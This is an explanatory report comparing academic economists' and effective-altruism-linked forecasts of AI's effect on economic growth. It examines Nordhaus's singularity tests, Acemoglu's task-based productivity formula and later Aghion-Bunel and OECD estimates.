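# Economists' and academics' models of AI growth and timelines compared with those from effective altruism

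## Two groups of forecasters and the questions they ask

Published estimates of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to annual economic growth over about a decade range from under 0.1 percentage points to about 30. Most of the low estimates come from academic economists and official bodies such as the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. The highest comes from a research organisation with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members look for ways to do the most good with limited money and time. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, so the effect would barely show in the statistics at the low end of the range and would be unprecedented at the high end.

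*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) puts fourteen estimates into one table. The lowest, from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, is 0.07 percentage points a year, and eleven others lie between 0.1 and 2.8. Nearly all of the spread comes from the remaining two, which are 18 for a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh and 30 for GATE, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI.

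The figures also measure different things. Acemoglu's is for US productivity and GATE's is for world output, and both of the top entries are total growth rates, not additions to an existing rate. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the difference between Acemoglu and Korinek at 25-fold, but it does so by dividing 18% a year by Acemoglu's 0.71% over ten years. If both are expressed as yearly rates, the ratio is about 250. A model's output also doesn't always match its author's own forecast. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, said he did not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

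### Dates and growth rates

A timeline model gives a date by which AI will reach some capability, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level). A growth model projects economic output over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by staff, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when firms build it into widely used products, and when it begins to affect productivity or employment on a large scale. Computer scientists usually forecast when the capability will exist, while economists forecast its effect on the economy. A prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

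Forecasts from the same group of experts can vary widely depending on what they are asked to predict. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. AI progress since then has made both forecasts outdated. The 69-year gap may partly reflect the time deployment takes and partly the wording of the questions, both of which Sarma and colleagues mention.

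Some economists expect AI to become highly capable early but to raise growth slowly. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University is the clearest case. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, lists him among the commentators who already regard OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, as a kind of AGI. Yet in *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* (2025), Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth, and says this isn't because he is pessimistic about the models. He gave the same figure in a later talk, with growth rising from about 2% to about 2.5%, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). In remarks reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he argues that stronger AI makes the weaknesses of everything else matter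 more, including energy, regulation, data and slow institutions. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, holds a similar view in an article summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but expects its effects on growth to be modest for a decade or two.

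The two kinds of model can also be combined. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has one module that turns investment into computing power for AI, a second that turns computing power into a share of tasks that AI can do, and a third that turns automation into output, part of which is reinvested in AI. The same simulation therefore produces both a timeline and a growth rate, and an error in the timeline carries over into the growth rate.

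### Who built the models

An EA-origin framework is a model of AI timelines or growth that an organisation tied to effective altruism first built or funded. The most important of these organisations is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Ajeya Cotra wrote its 2020 report "Biological Anchors", which uses the cost of computing power to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, with the human brain as a yardstick. Tom Davidson followed with a 2021 report on growth and a 2023 model of how fast AI would improve once it began to speed up its own development. Epoch AI also belongs in this group, though the evidence for its funding is thin. Longterm Wiki, a site with machine-written summaries, records $4.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2025.

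Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, began as a check on Cotra's forecast of transformative AI. Cotra had put the probability of such AI at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100, and by her definition it would make world output grow by 20–30% a year. Davidson reasoned that strong economic grounds for expecting growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would rule out her forecast. He found no such grounds, and concluded that explosive growth this century was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too.

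Among academic economists, Nordhaus (2017) observed in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that the standard discussion among computer scientists contained no explicit economic analysis. He set out to supply one and test it on US data, and a journal published the final version of the paper in 2021. Work by Acemoglu, by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and by a team at the OECD instead starts from data on what workers do and how much AI helps them.

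| Work | Home of the authors | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Yale | Whether US data point towards runaway growth, and how far off it would be |
| Acemoglu | MIT | US productivity over ten years |
| OECD team | OECD | Productivity growth over ten years |
| Korinek and Suh | Academic economics | Output and wages on the way to full automation |
| Cotra | Open Philanthropy | The date of transformative AI |
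| Davidson | Open Philanthropy | Whether explosive growth by 2100 is plausible |
| *GATE* | Epoch AI | AI investment, automation and world output together |

The two groups have always overlapped, and they now overlap more. Korinek, whose scenario is the second highest in Cunningham's table, is a professor at the University of Virginia. He and Philip Trammell wrote the main academic review of growth under full automation, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), which sets out the conditions for an acceleration but gives no probabilities. Both men had reviewed drafts of Davidson's report, and Jones had commented on it. Trammell later became a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, where he worked with Jones, and now heads economics at Epoch AI. Davidson has moved the opposite way. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin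 and colleagues, 2026), which he wrote with Korinek and others, appeared in the economists' own working-paper series. Open Philanthropy paid for a large survey of economists and AI experts, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), whose joint first author Ezra Karger works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

Economists also disagree among themselves about AI and growth. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl describe the profession as far from a consensus, and cite Acemoglu and Jones as an example of leading economists whose views differ widely.

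### The economists' vocabulary

*Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a bakery goes from baking 1,000 loaves a day to 1,010 with the same staff and ovens, its TFP has risen by 1%. For a whole economy, statisticians estimate TFP growth by taking the growth of output and subtracting the part explained by extra labour and capital. Economists usually use this remainder to measure technical progress.

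The *capital share* is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. If workers receive 67% of national income, the capital share is 33%. With that share, a 1% rise in TFP eventually raises output per worker by about 1.5% (1 divided by 0.67), because firms respond to higher productivity by installing more equipment. Aghion and Bunel use a factor of about 1.5, and the OECD team's estimate of 0.25–0.6 percentage points a year for TFP becomes 0.4–0.9 for labour productivity. Part of the difference between one author's TFP figure and another's labour productivity figure therefore comes from this conversion.

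The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input replaces another. Formally, it is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%. A common way to write output *Y* from machines *K* and labour *L*, with equal weights, is

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε and ε is the elasticity.

Suppose one machine and one unit of labour produce one unit of output, and the number of machines then rises to 100. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2, output rises to about 30. If it is 0.5, output rises to just under 2, and adding more machines can never raise it past 2 because the single unit of labour limits production. In general, the cheaper input can take over when the elasticity is above one, but the scarce input limits output when it is below one. Trammell and Korinek put the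 present elasticity at no more than one. Their central question is whether and when AI will raise it enough for capital to drive growth on its own.

A *task-based model* treats output as the result of many tasks, each done by people or machines. Suppose an accountant spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on data entry and 30 on advice to clients. Even free software that does the data entry instantly would let her serve at most a third more clients (40 divided by 30). Advice is now the *bottleneck*, or weak link, which is the task that stays slow and limits the total. Output in such a model can grow because machines take on more kinds of task or because they get better and more numerous at the tasks they already do, but a bottleneck limits how much the second can add.

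A *level effect* is a one-time rise in output, and a *growth effect* is a lasting rise in its growth rate. Cunningham reproduces a 2023 example from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and cognitive work is 60% of the economy, output rises by 18%. With background growth of 1.5% a year, an economy that starts at 100 would reach about 135 after twenty years without AI, and about 159 if AI adds the 18% over the first ten years. If AI also speeds up innovation enough to add one point to growth every year, the economy would reach about 193. Cunningham's table lists this last scenario at 2.8 points a year, apparently 1.8 from the level effect and 1 from the growth effect, although only the growth effect would continue after the first ten years.

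### Two growth thresholds

Nordhaus dates an *economic singularity*, his term for accelerating growth driven by information technology, from the time when growth passes 20% a year. Davidson sets *explosive growth* at more than 30% a year for world output, about ten times the recent rate. The time that output needs to double at a growth rate *g* is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*):

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
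|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

Both thresholds are conventions. In Nordhaus's theory, growth has no upper bound once the process starts, and 20% marks the point at which it would be obvious. East Asian economies peaked at around 12% a year while they were catching up, so even the lower threshold is well outside past experience. Most people would call Korinek and Suh's 18% a year explosive, but it is below both thresholds.

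*Transformative AI* is a looser term. Cotra ties it to growth of 20–30% a year, while Trammell and Korinek give no growth rate and use it to mean AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital alone can drive growth. An economist who rejects transformative AI by Cotra's definition is making a claim about output and need not have any view about what AI can do.

### Structure, inputs and question

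Two forecasts can differ because their models use different equations, because the modellers put different numbers into the same equations, or because the forecasts are about different things. Published comparisons often don't distinguish between these reasons.

Acemoglu's calculation multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the saving on each. It has no channel through which AI could speed up research, so it gives a level effect whatever numbers go into it. Models of explosive growth include such a channel, and their results depend on its details. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that the standard models let research accelerate without limit as the number of researchers rises. He adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully be done at once. If the ceiling rises only slowly, automated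 research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

Different inputs to the same formula can produce a tenfold difference in estimates. Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula but read the empirical literature differently, and their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, compared with his 0.07.

Cunningham (2026) argues in *Taking AGI literally bananas* that models with bottlenecks describe a world before AGI. If some task still needs people, AI and human labour are not interchangeable, and the economy has not reached the condition that forecasters of explosive growth have in mind. On this reading, Jones and Epoch AI need not contradict each other. The argument works well for bottlenecks caused by the need for human labour. It is weaker against Cowen, whose constraints include energy and regulation, because energy would remain scarce and regulation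 slow even if AI could do every job.

Researchers disagree about which of the three matters most. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap largely to AI researchers expecting AGI when most economists do not. If so, the gap should shrink once both groups consider the same AI capabilities. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) traces the gap to assumptions about which tasks AI can cover, how much tasks depend on one another, how fast firms adopt AI and reorganise, and whether innovation itself responds. Those disagreements would remain even if both groups agreed on AI's capabilities. One way to test this is to specify the capabilities in advance and ask people how the economy would respond, as Karger and colleagues designed their survey to do.

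## Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Between 1940 and 2014, the cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year after inflation. But US productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970. Nordhaus asked what would have to be true for cheap computing to transform growth, and whether US statistics showed any sign of this happening.

Nordhaus's answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between information and everything else, which measures how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labour, energy and raw materials, and other consumer goods, such as food. If it can replace them easily, growth will rise, perhaps enormously, but otherwise further improvements in computing will eventually make no difference to the economy. In Nordhaus's example, going from two pilots in a plane to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none,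 as with a drone, removes the need for that labour altogether.

Nordhaus first circulated the paper in September 2015 and revised it in January 2017. His conclusion that the singularity is not near stayed the same through to publication. In the introduction to the published version, which a finance blog reprinted in *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), he calls this conclusion tentative and adds that the tests can give early warning. The results below come from the 2017 revision, whose data end between 2012 and 2015, before the current generation of AI.

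### What happens if consumers switch to information

Suppose an economy makes only information and handicrafts, and productivity rises quickly in information but barely in handicrafts. Information then keeps getting cheaper relative to handicrafts. If the elasticity of substitution between the two goods is below one, consumers spend a growing share of their money on handicrafts, and overall growth falls towards the slow sector's rate. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If the elasticity is above one, spending shifts towards information and overall growth rises, which Nordhaus calls "growth euphoria".

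The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts grows at (ε − 1) × (h₁ − h₂), where ε is the elasticity and h₁ and h₂ are the productivity growth rates of the two sectors. Nordhaus applies this formula to computers, whose price was falling by about 10% a year relative to other goods. With an elasticity of 1.25, their share of consumption would rise by 2.5% a year, from 2.0% in 2000 to 2.6% a decade later, which is close to what happened. But this would raise the growth of total consumption only from 1.20% to 1.26% a year, because computers are a small part of spending.

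Even if consumers spent everything on information, consumption couldn't grow faster than productivity in the information sector. Demand can therefore raise growth to a high level but can't make it accelerate without limit.

Nordhaus also checked whether US consumers behave this way, using 89 categories of spending from 1929 onwards. On average, categories whose relative prices fell took a slightly smaller share of spending, so demand was inelastic and the shift between categories slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. From 1990 to 2013 the relationship was reversed, but it wasn't statistically significant. Six information-technology categories together gained share as their prices fell. Internet services' share grew rapidly, but video equipment lost share even though it became much cheaper.

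### Why growth has no limit on the supply side

The result that gives the paper its title comes from production. Nordhaus takes a standard growth model with two inputs. One is information capital, *K*, and he puts all other inputs into labour, *L*. Technology, *A*, makes each unit of capital more effective, so that output depends on effective capital, *AK*, and on labour:

*Y* = *F*(*AK*, *L*)

The economy saves a constant fraction *s* of its output and invests it in new capital, while a fraction δ of existing capital wears out each year. If *h* is the growth rate of *A* and *n* the growth rate of labour, output grows at

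g(*Y*) = α[*h* + g(*K*)] + (1 − α)*n*

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. In a perfectly competitive economy it equals the capital share.

If the elasticity of substitution is one, α does not change and growth settles at a constant rate. If the elasticity is below one, α falls towards zero as effective capital accumulates, because labour is the scarce input. Output then grows only as fast as the labour force, and output per person stops growing.

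If the elasticity is above one, α rises towards one. Labour stops mattering, and output becomes proportional to effective capital, *Y* = *cAK*, where *c* is a constant. The capital stock then grows at *sY*/*K* − δ, which is *scA* − δ. Since *A* keeps rising, so does the growth rate of capital, and output grows at

g(*Y*) = *h* + *scA* − δ

Each machine produces more every year, so the same saving rate pays for a larger percentage increase in the number of machines each year. With *h* at 10% a year, *scA* doubles about every seven years. Trammell and Korinek describe the same process with robots that double in number in the first year and triple in the next.

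Growth in this model is still finite at every date, whereas in some other models output becomes infinite on a particular day. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that Nordhaus's tests don't distinguish between the two kinds of model.

Natural resources could stop the acceleration. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed input, such as land, that always earns 5% of income. Growth then settles at a constant rate more than ten times the rate before automation. Nordhaus is less worried about resources. He notes that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, an early computer, and argues that other inputs could shrink similarly.

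To estimate how long the process would take, he simulated an economy with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital productivity rising by 10% a year. Growth becomes extremely high after about 70 years. It would take considerably longer if capital productivity grew more slowly.

Wages are also growing by 200% a year by year 80 of the simulation, even though labour's share of income is falling towards zero. Wages rise because capital and labour are still imperfect substitutes, so a huge stock of capital makes each worker more valuable. The result depends on treating all workers as alike. If information capital could replace unskilled workers perfectly, their wages would fall along with the price of capital while skilled workers' wages rose.

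### The six tests

Nordhaus announces five tests in the text of the 2017 revision, but his summary table has six because he added one for mismeasured productivity. The list also seems to have changed between versions. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the paper, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson counted six predictions and treated the elasticity as additional evidence, whereas in the 2017 revision it is one of the six. An appendix table in that revision, which none of the six tests uses, shows wage growth slowing from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000, although an approaching singularity should have raised it.

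#### Elasticity of substitution

A singularity needs an elasticity between capital and labour above one. Past estimates fall on both sides. Nordhaus cites a 2014 study by Karabarbounis and Neiman that puts it at about 1.25, and one from the same year by Oberfield and Raval that finds 0.7 for US manufacturing. His own estimates for US business outside farming depend on whether he lets technology favour one input over the other, which he does by adding a time trend:

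| Period | Without a trend | With a trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| 1948–1965 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 | 0.83 |

Nordhaus calls the result ambiguous, but in his simulation technology improves only capital. The trend allows for this kind of lasting bias, so the estimates with a trend match his model better, and all of them are below one. These estimates are imprecise, and most are no longer significantly different from one after he corrects for errors that persist from year to year. Hanson was more confident than Nordhaus and wrote that the best estimates put the elasticity below one.

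The estimates are higher for information capital. Nordhaus gets 1.57 for information-processing equipment over 1929–2015, but only 0.71 for 2000–2015. His estimate for software in the later period is higher, at 1.25.

The elasticity may not have a fixed value to estimate. Nordhaus sees no reason why it should stay constant, and *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) raises the older objection that "capital" covers such different things that its elasticity may not be a stable feature of the economy.

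#### Productivity growth

Productivity growth should rise as a singularity approaches. US total factor productivity growth instead rose from the late nineteenth century to the 1950s and then fell, averaging 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. Nordhaus scores this test as clearly negative. He adds that a positive result wouldn't have proved much, since productivity can accelerate for many reasons.

#### Capital share

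One of the two tests that came out positive is whether the share of US income that doesn't go to workers is rising. It has risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990, and by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000.

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time the capital share passes 80%. He therefore extended the share's post-2000 trend of 0.47 percentage points a year in a straight line and found that the share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years depending on the period he used to estimate the trend. The share was around 40% in 2015, so rising another 40 points at that rate would take about 85 years.

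The increase may have little to do with computers. Nordhaus's measure counts everything except workers' pay as capital income, including depreciation, mineral royalties and the earnings of the self-employed. He cites work by Matthew Rognlie that attributes much of the rise to housing, and treats his own figure as an upper bound. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* adds markups, the amount by which firms' prices exceed their costs, as another possible cause. Higher rents and markups both raise the measured capital share even if machines don't replace any workers.

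#### Capital-output ratio

Nordhaus expected a singularity to make capital, adjusted for quality, grow faster and faster relative to output. This test is negative. In the United States, the ratio of private capital to output fell by 0.5% a year from 1960 to 1990, 1.2% a year in the 1990s and 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012. Information-processing equipment grew faster than output, but its lead shrank from 6.4% a year in the earliest period to 3.9% in the latest.

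His wording of the prediction doesn't quite match his equations. When the elasticity is above one, effective capital at first grows much faster than output, but the two growth rates converge as output becomes proportional to capital. The ratio of capital to output should therefore rise quickly and then level off. The test fails under either version of the prediction, because the actual ratio fell.

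#### Share of information capital

Near a singularity, almost all capital should be information capital. The two main kinds are information-processing equipment and intellectual property such as software and research. Together they made up 4.6% of private capital in 1960, 9.1% in 1990 and 10.1% in 2012. Nordhaus counts this test as positive, and calculates that at the 1960–2012 growth rate the share would take more than a century to reach 80%. Most of the increase came before 1990, though, and the share of information-processing equipment has fallen since then.

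#### Mismeasurement

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that productivity was surging in Silicon Valley and that official statistics missed it. Nordhaus accepts that the statistics miss some improvements, such as the cameras built into phones. But businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002. If the statistics understate how much that equipment has improved, the gain should appear as higher productivity in the industries that use it. For example, an airline with better software would fill more seats with the same planes and staff, so its measured productivity would rise.

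Nordhaus therefore looked for a general acceleration outside the technology industries between 1987 and 2014, and found none. Only computers and electronics stood out. Productivity in that industry grew by almost 8% a year, but its growth slowed after 2000.

That leaves the technology that consumers buy directly, which was about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus supposes that statisticians understate its productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year, which he regards as an upper bound, and concludes that this would hide only 0.025 points of national productivity growth. The correct figure is ten times larger, at 0.25 points (2.5% of 10). That would matter when total factor productivity is growing by 1% a year, but it is far too little to conceal a singularity.

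### How early the tests could give warning

The capital share is the only test that gives a specific date, so the calculation below uses Nordhaus's equations to show how the share would behave in his model as a singularity approached. The calculation is this report's own.

With a constant elasticity, the odds of capital's share (the share divided by one minus the share) grow at (ε − 1)/ε times the rate at which effective capital outgrows labour. For an elasticity of 1.25, that multiplier is 0.2. Suppose that capital productivity rises by 10% a year, as in the simulation, that the capital stock grows by 4% a year and that labour is constant. Effective capital then outgrows labour by 14% a year, and the odds grow by 2.8% a year. At a capital share of 35%, the share itself rises by

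0.35 × 0.65 × 2.8 ≈ 0.64 percentage points a year.

Nordhaus measured 0.47 after 2000. The trend he used to place the singularity around 2100 is therefore not much slower than the one his model would produce on the way to a much earlier singularity. The table follows the model forward from that starting point, assuming a constant saving rate and that 5% of capital wears out each year:

| Years from start | Capital share | Output growth per year |
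|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 5% |
| 10 | 42% | 6% |
| 20 | 50% | 8% |
| 30 | 58% | 11% |
| 40 | 68% | 15% |
| 50 | 78% | 23% |

Growth passes 20% between years 40 and 50. Nordhaus's method of extrapolating in a straight line from the starting trend of 0.64 points a year would put the share at 80% only after 70 years, so it would overstate the wait. The share's rate of increase is also a poor signal, because it rises only from about 7 points a decade to about 10 while output growth more than quadruples.

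Other statistics would show much sooner whether an economy was on this path. At a capital share of 35%, total factor productivity in the model grows by 3.5% a year (35% of 10%), compared with 1.0% in the United States after 2000. The ratio of effective capital to output rises by about 9% a year in the model, while the US ratio was falling slightly. These comparisons support Nordhaus's conclusion that the US economy was not on this path, and suggest that the capital share was rising for other reasons.

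The economy could still have been at a much earlier point on the path. Capital in the model means information capital, but the test uses income from all capital. If information capital earned 5% of national income, its share would rise by only about 0.13 percentage points a year, and its improvement would add half a percentage point to productivity growth. Housing and markups could easily hide such a small change in the overall capital share.

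These assumptions imply decades of warning, because growth takes more than 40 years to reach 20% even when the share starts at 35%. But the warning is that long only because the elasticity and the rate of technical progress stay constant. If AI suddenly raised either one, data from earlier years would not have predicted the change.

### Objections to the tests

Hanson's post is often more endorsement than critique. He thought the paper set a good standard and asked whether anyone could find a simple singularity model that fitted the data better. But in *Failed Singularity Model* he pointed out that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes, and that many other singularity models are possible.

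Nordhaus's most important omission is AI that does research, which could raise *h* itself. He knew of growth models in which the economy produces its own new ideas and growth can increase without limit. He set them aside because productivity had not accelerated and because the models lacked diminishing returns to research. He later describes superintelligent machines taking over the work of automation and automating tasks faster than people could invent new ones, but neither his equations nor his tests include this possibility.

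A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, objected that Nordhaus had looked only at historical economic data. The commenter argued that if AI begins to improve itself once it crosses some threshold, no sign of this would appear in those data beforehand.

A model in Trammell and Korinek shows how that could happen without any self-improvement. Suppose engineers can already build a robot that does any job, but at a high fixed cost. As long as human workers are cheaper, firms build no robots. Wages rise at their normal pace, the capital share is constant, and the measured elasticity of substitution is exactly one. Once wages have risen enough to make robots worth building, capital and labour become perfect substitutes at the margin and growth starts to accelerate. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth will probably come at some point "whether or not economic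 data suggest that it is imminent".

The elasticity test could also fail if AI learns from data that work generates. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which these data train AI to do more of the work. The data improve the machines already in use, make further tasks worth automating and never wear out. Once the model also lets capital accumulate, output becomes infinite in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements. Because machines replace people task by task, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour need not exceed one at any point along the way, so an estimate below one would not rule out a singularity in such an economy.

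The tests also rely on a short period of history. Most of the series begin after the Second World War, and the trend behind the 2100 date covers about fifteen years. Forecasts based on much longer records can be very different, as David Roodman's was when he used data on thousands of years of world output for Open Philanthropy.

Even so, some effective altruists who discussed the published paper accepted it as evidence against an early singularity. One argued that periods of acceleration and of stagnation tend to persist, so about forty years of relatively slow growth should make acceleration in the near future less likely. On the economic evidence alone, he thought the chance of a singularity by 2100 was probably under 50%. He also thought that even if a singularity were a century away, the prospect of it would be among the most important facts about the future.

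If the threshold argument is right that a singularity would leave no trace in economic data until it began, then earlier data can't count for or against one, and the case for expecting one soon has to come from evidence about AI itself. Nordhaus's tests are better suited to the claim that computing was already pushing the economy towards runaway growth, and their results on data up to 2015 are strong evidence against that claim.

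Davidson relies on much the same condition as Nordhaus. He takes growth models economists designed to explain recent steady growth, changes them so capital substitutes very effectively for labour, and finds that they typically predict explosive growth. Nordhaus estimated the elasticity of substitution from past data, whereas Davidson asks what would happen if advanced AI raised it.

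## How task-based models turn job data into productivity forecasts

Task-based forecasts start with experiments on how much time AI saves in particular kinds of work and scale the savings up to the whole economy, whereas Nordhaus looked for the effects of computing in national statistics. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) used the task-based method to estimate that AI would raise US total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. After he circulated a first version in April 2024, economists at the OECD, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and elsewhere adapted his method. Most of their results are several times higher than his, mainly because they chose different inputs.

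### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu's formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, which relates a small productivity gain in one part of the economy to the productivity of the whole. If trucking makes up 5% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper to provide, total productivity rises by 0.5% (5% of 10%). Firms will also ship more goods and keep smaller stocks, but economists can ignore these responses when the change is small. Firms had already chosen the amount of trucking that suited them at the old price, so using slightly more adds almost nothing to the direct saving.

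In Acemoglu's model, AI can take over a task or help the worker who does it. Either way the task costs less, and

TFP gain = share of GDP from tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

He calculates each of these two factors by multiplying two numbers, so the estimate needs four inputs.

### Acemoglu's four inputs

Acemoglu starts with the tasks exposed to AI, which make up 19.9% of GDP. The figure is based on Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who counted work as exposed if a language model could significantly reduce the time it takes. Exposure therefore includes tasks that AI would only speed up as well as those it would take over.

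Firms won't use AI on all of these tasks, because introducing it can cost more than it saves. Acemoglu assumes using AI will be worthwhile for 23% of them within ten years. This number comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied computer vision (software that interprets images) because the cost data for it were better than for other kinds of AI. Multiplying 19.9% by 23% gives 4.6%, the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect.

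Acemoglu based the saving on each task on two experiments, according to Aghion and Bunel's review of the formula in *AI and Growth* (2024). Noy and Zhang found a 40% gain for analysts, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-service staff became 14% more productive in their first month with an AI assistant, which gives an average of 27%. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, in which Peng and colleagues found a 56% gain for programmers, because he considered the task too narrow. Including it would have raised the average to 37% and his final estimate from 0.66% to about 0.9%.

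In this calculation, AI saves only on labour, which is part of a task's total cost. The first version of the paper put labour's share of that cost at 57%, while the later estimate of 0.66% implies about 53.5%. With the lower share, a 27% saving on labour reduces the total cost of a task by 14.4%.

Of every $100 of US output, about $20 comes from exposed tasks. AI is worth using on $4.58 of that, of which $2.45 is the cost of labour, and it saves 27% of the $2.45, or 66 cents:

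0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years.

With a labour share of 57%, the result is 0.71%, the figure in Cunningham's table of forecasts. Both versions come to about 0.07 percentage points a year. US productivity grew by about 1% a year between 2000 and 2014, so AI would raise that rate to about 1.07%. Output would rise somewhat more because of extra investment. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives Acemoglu's estimate for GDP as 1% or 1.5%.

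Acemoglu then lowers his productivity estimate to 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Helping a customer who has forgotten a password is easy because the answer is known and the firm can see at once whether it worked. Deciding whether to lend to a struggling company is harder because the right answer depends on the circumstances and the bank may not find out for years whether it chose well. Acemoglu expects AI to save less on such tasks. His correction removes about a fifth of the gain, roughly what would happen if a quarter of the affected tasks were hard and AI saved only a quarter as much on them.

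The correction makes sense for the models the experiments tested. But Acemoglu makes no matching upward correction for AI improvements over the ten years his forecast covers.

### Other inputs in the same formula

Aghion and Bunel kept the formula and Acemoglu's original labour share, but chose higher values for everything else:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
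| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.1 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

Aghion and Bunel's most defensible change is to the share of exposed tasks for which AI is cost-effective. Svanberg and colleagues' estimate of 23% applies at current costs, but they also modelled falling costs. Aghion and Bunel cite research showing that the cost of computation had fallen by 22% a year. If that continued, AI would be cost-effective for about 50% of exposed tasks after ten years, or about 80% if costs halved every year.

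Exposure affects the result most, and Aghion and Bunel's choice of figure for it is weaker. Their 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who looked at the abilities that jobs require rather than at individual tasks. A job can require many abilities that AI has even if AI can't save time on most of the work, so the 60% probably doesn't measure the same thing as Acemoglu's 19.9%. With 19.9% and Aghion and Bunel's other inputs, the formula gives 0.23 percentage points a year instead of 0.68.

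They estimate the saving on labour by averaging all three experiments, using the later result from the customer-service study, where the gain settled at about 25% after three months. They treat a gain in productivity as an equal reduction in labour costs, which overstates large savings. For example, a worker who handles 25% more calls an hour costs only 20% less per call.

Aghion and Bunel regard 0.68 as the middle of a range from 0.07 to 1.24 points, depending on which studies one believes. Their second estimate needs no data on tasks but assumes that AI will resemble earlier technologies. In Europe, labour productivity growth rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in the 1920s as factories adopted electricity. In the United States, it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s, and later fell to 1.0%. If AI matched one of these episodes,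 it would add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth for a while, or roughly 0.5 to 0.9 points to TFP growth.

#### The OECD estimates

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD (2025) apply Acemoglu's framework to individual industries and vary how quickly firms adopt AI. They also add two effects that his formula leaves out. When one industry's products become cheaper, its business customers save money, which raises the total productivity gain. But industries that benefit little from AI may come to make up a larger share of the economy, which lowers the total.

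Their first paper, *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), assumed a saving of 30% per task and estimated that AI would add 0.25–0.6 points a year to US productivity growth. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues reviewed their own and related work in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025) and raised the range to 0.3–0.7 points. Filippucci, Gal and Schief modelled 65 US industries in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and estimated a gain of up to 0.9 points.

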